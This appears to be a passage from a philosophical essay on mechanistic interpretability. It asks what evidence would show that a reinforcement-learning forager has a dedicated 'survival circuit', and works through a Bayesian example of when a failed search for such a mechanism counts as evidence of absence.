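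All the units may contribute to a single direction in the network's activity, and removing that direction may abolish the defences and spare everything else. This result is a clear success on the intermediate view, but a defender of dedicated pathways can agree only if directions count as parts. The researchers should also expect to find rival candidates for the mechanism, because *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that a single algorithm could match several different regions of a network's activity.

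Someone who holds the dispositional view still has a practical reason to care about the threat direction. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook describe how CLIP, an image-recognition model, mistook an apple for a phone when someone stuck a label saying "phone" on it. They argue that ordinary testing would not have predicted this, but that it was easy to explain once researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both pictures and words. Knowing what feeds into the threat direction could similarly reveal which harmless things would frighten the forager, or which dangerous ones it would miss.

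The researchers may find several partial mechanisms, such as one group of units that matters only for lava and another that matters only for predators. A defender of dedicated pathways can say that the agent has two defence circuits, much as mice seem to have several. On the intermediate view, it matters whether the two groups influence each other. To test this, the researchers can put the agent between a predator and a lava pool. If it escapes both, but can't when they block the connections between the groups, the parts together organise its defence. If it runs into the lava, it has two separate reflexes. The dispositional view leads to the same conclusion if its criterion includes such double threats, since an agent that runs into lava doesn't defend itself reliably.

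Partial mechanisms can also overlap, so that each contributes a little to every defence and removing any one changes almost nothing. Removing several at once should then sharply reduce defensive behaviour. On the intermediate view, the overlapping parts form a mechanism, but they are hardly a dedicated pathway unless they do little else.

If the search finds no mechanism but the behaviour is reliable, someone who holds the dispositional view can still say that the agent has a survival circuit. They lack only the evidence that a mechanism would have given about untested conditions. Someone who requires a dedicated pathway has a reason to deny that the agent has a survival circuit, and a better search makes that reason stronger. The intermediate view is the hardest to apply, because researchers know that something inside the agent causes its behaviour but can't say whether the causes form a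 mechanism with distinguishable parts.

### When a failed search is evidence of absence

The practice agents make it possible to put a number on this. Suppose the search finds the mechanism in 18 of 20 agents that have one, and wrongly reports one in 1 of 20 agents that don't. The researchers think it equally likely that their own agent does or doesn't have such a mechanism, and the search finds nothing. A failure has a probability of 0.10 if the mechanism is there and 0.95 if it isn't, so the chance that it is there falls to

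0.10 / (0.10 + 0.95) ≈ 10 per cent.

If the search had found only 8 of the 20, the same failure would have lowered the chance from 50 per cent to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.95), or about 39 per cent. Without practice agents, the researchers don't know which of these situations they are in. For the same reason, Luo and colleagues didn't treat a failure on their own test as proof that there was no effect. They had checked that some directions could pass it, but they didn't know how often one part of it would miss a real effect.

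The calculation also applies only to the kinds of mechanism in the practice agents. An agent might store its level of alarm in the timing of its activity, and a search for directions at single moments could miss this however many trials it used. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the field relies on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise well. If the conjecture is false for some network, a search could fail because the network's defences work in a way that nobody would recognise.

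Finding what produces each of an agent's defensive behaviors can give much stronger evidence against a shared defensive state than repeated failures to find one. Suppose one set of connections accounts for all of the agent's avoidance of lava, another for its escapes from predators and a third for its detours around shock tiles, and removing any one set leaves the other two behaviors at full strength. A shared defensive state would then explain little of the agent's behavior.
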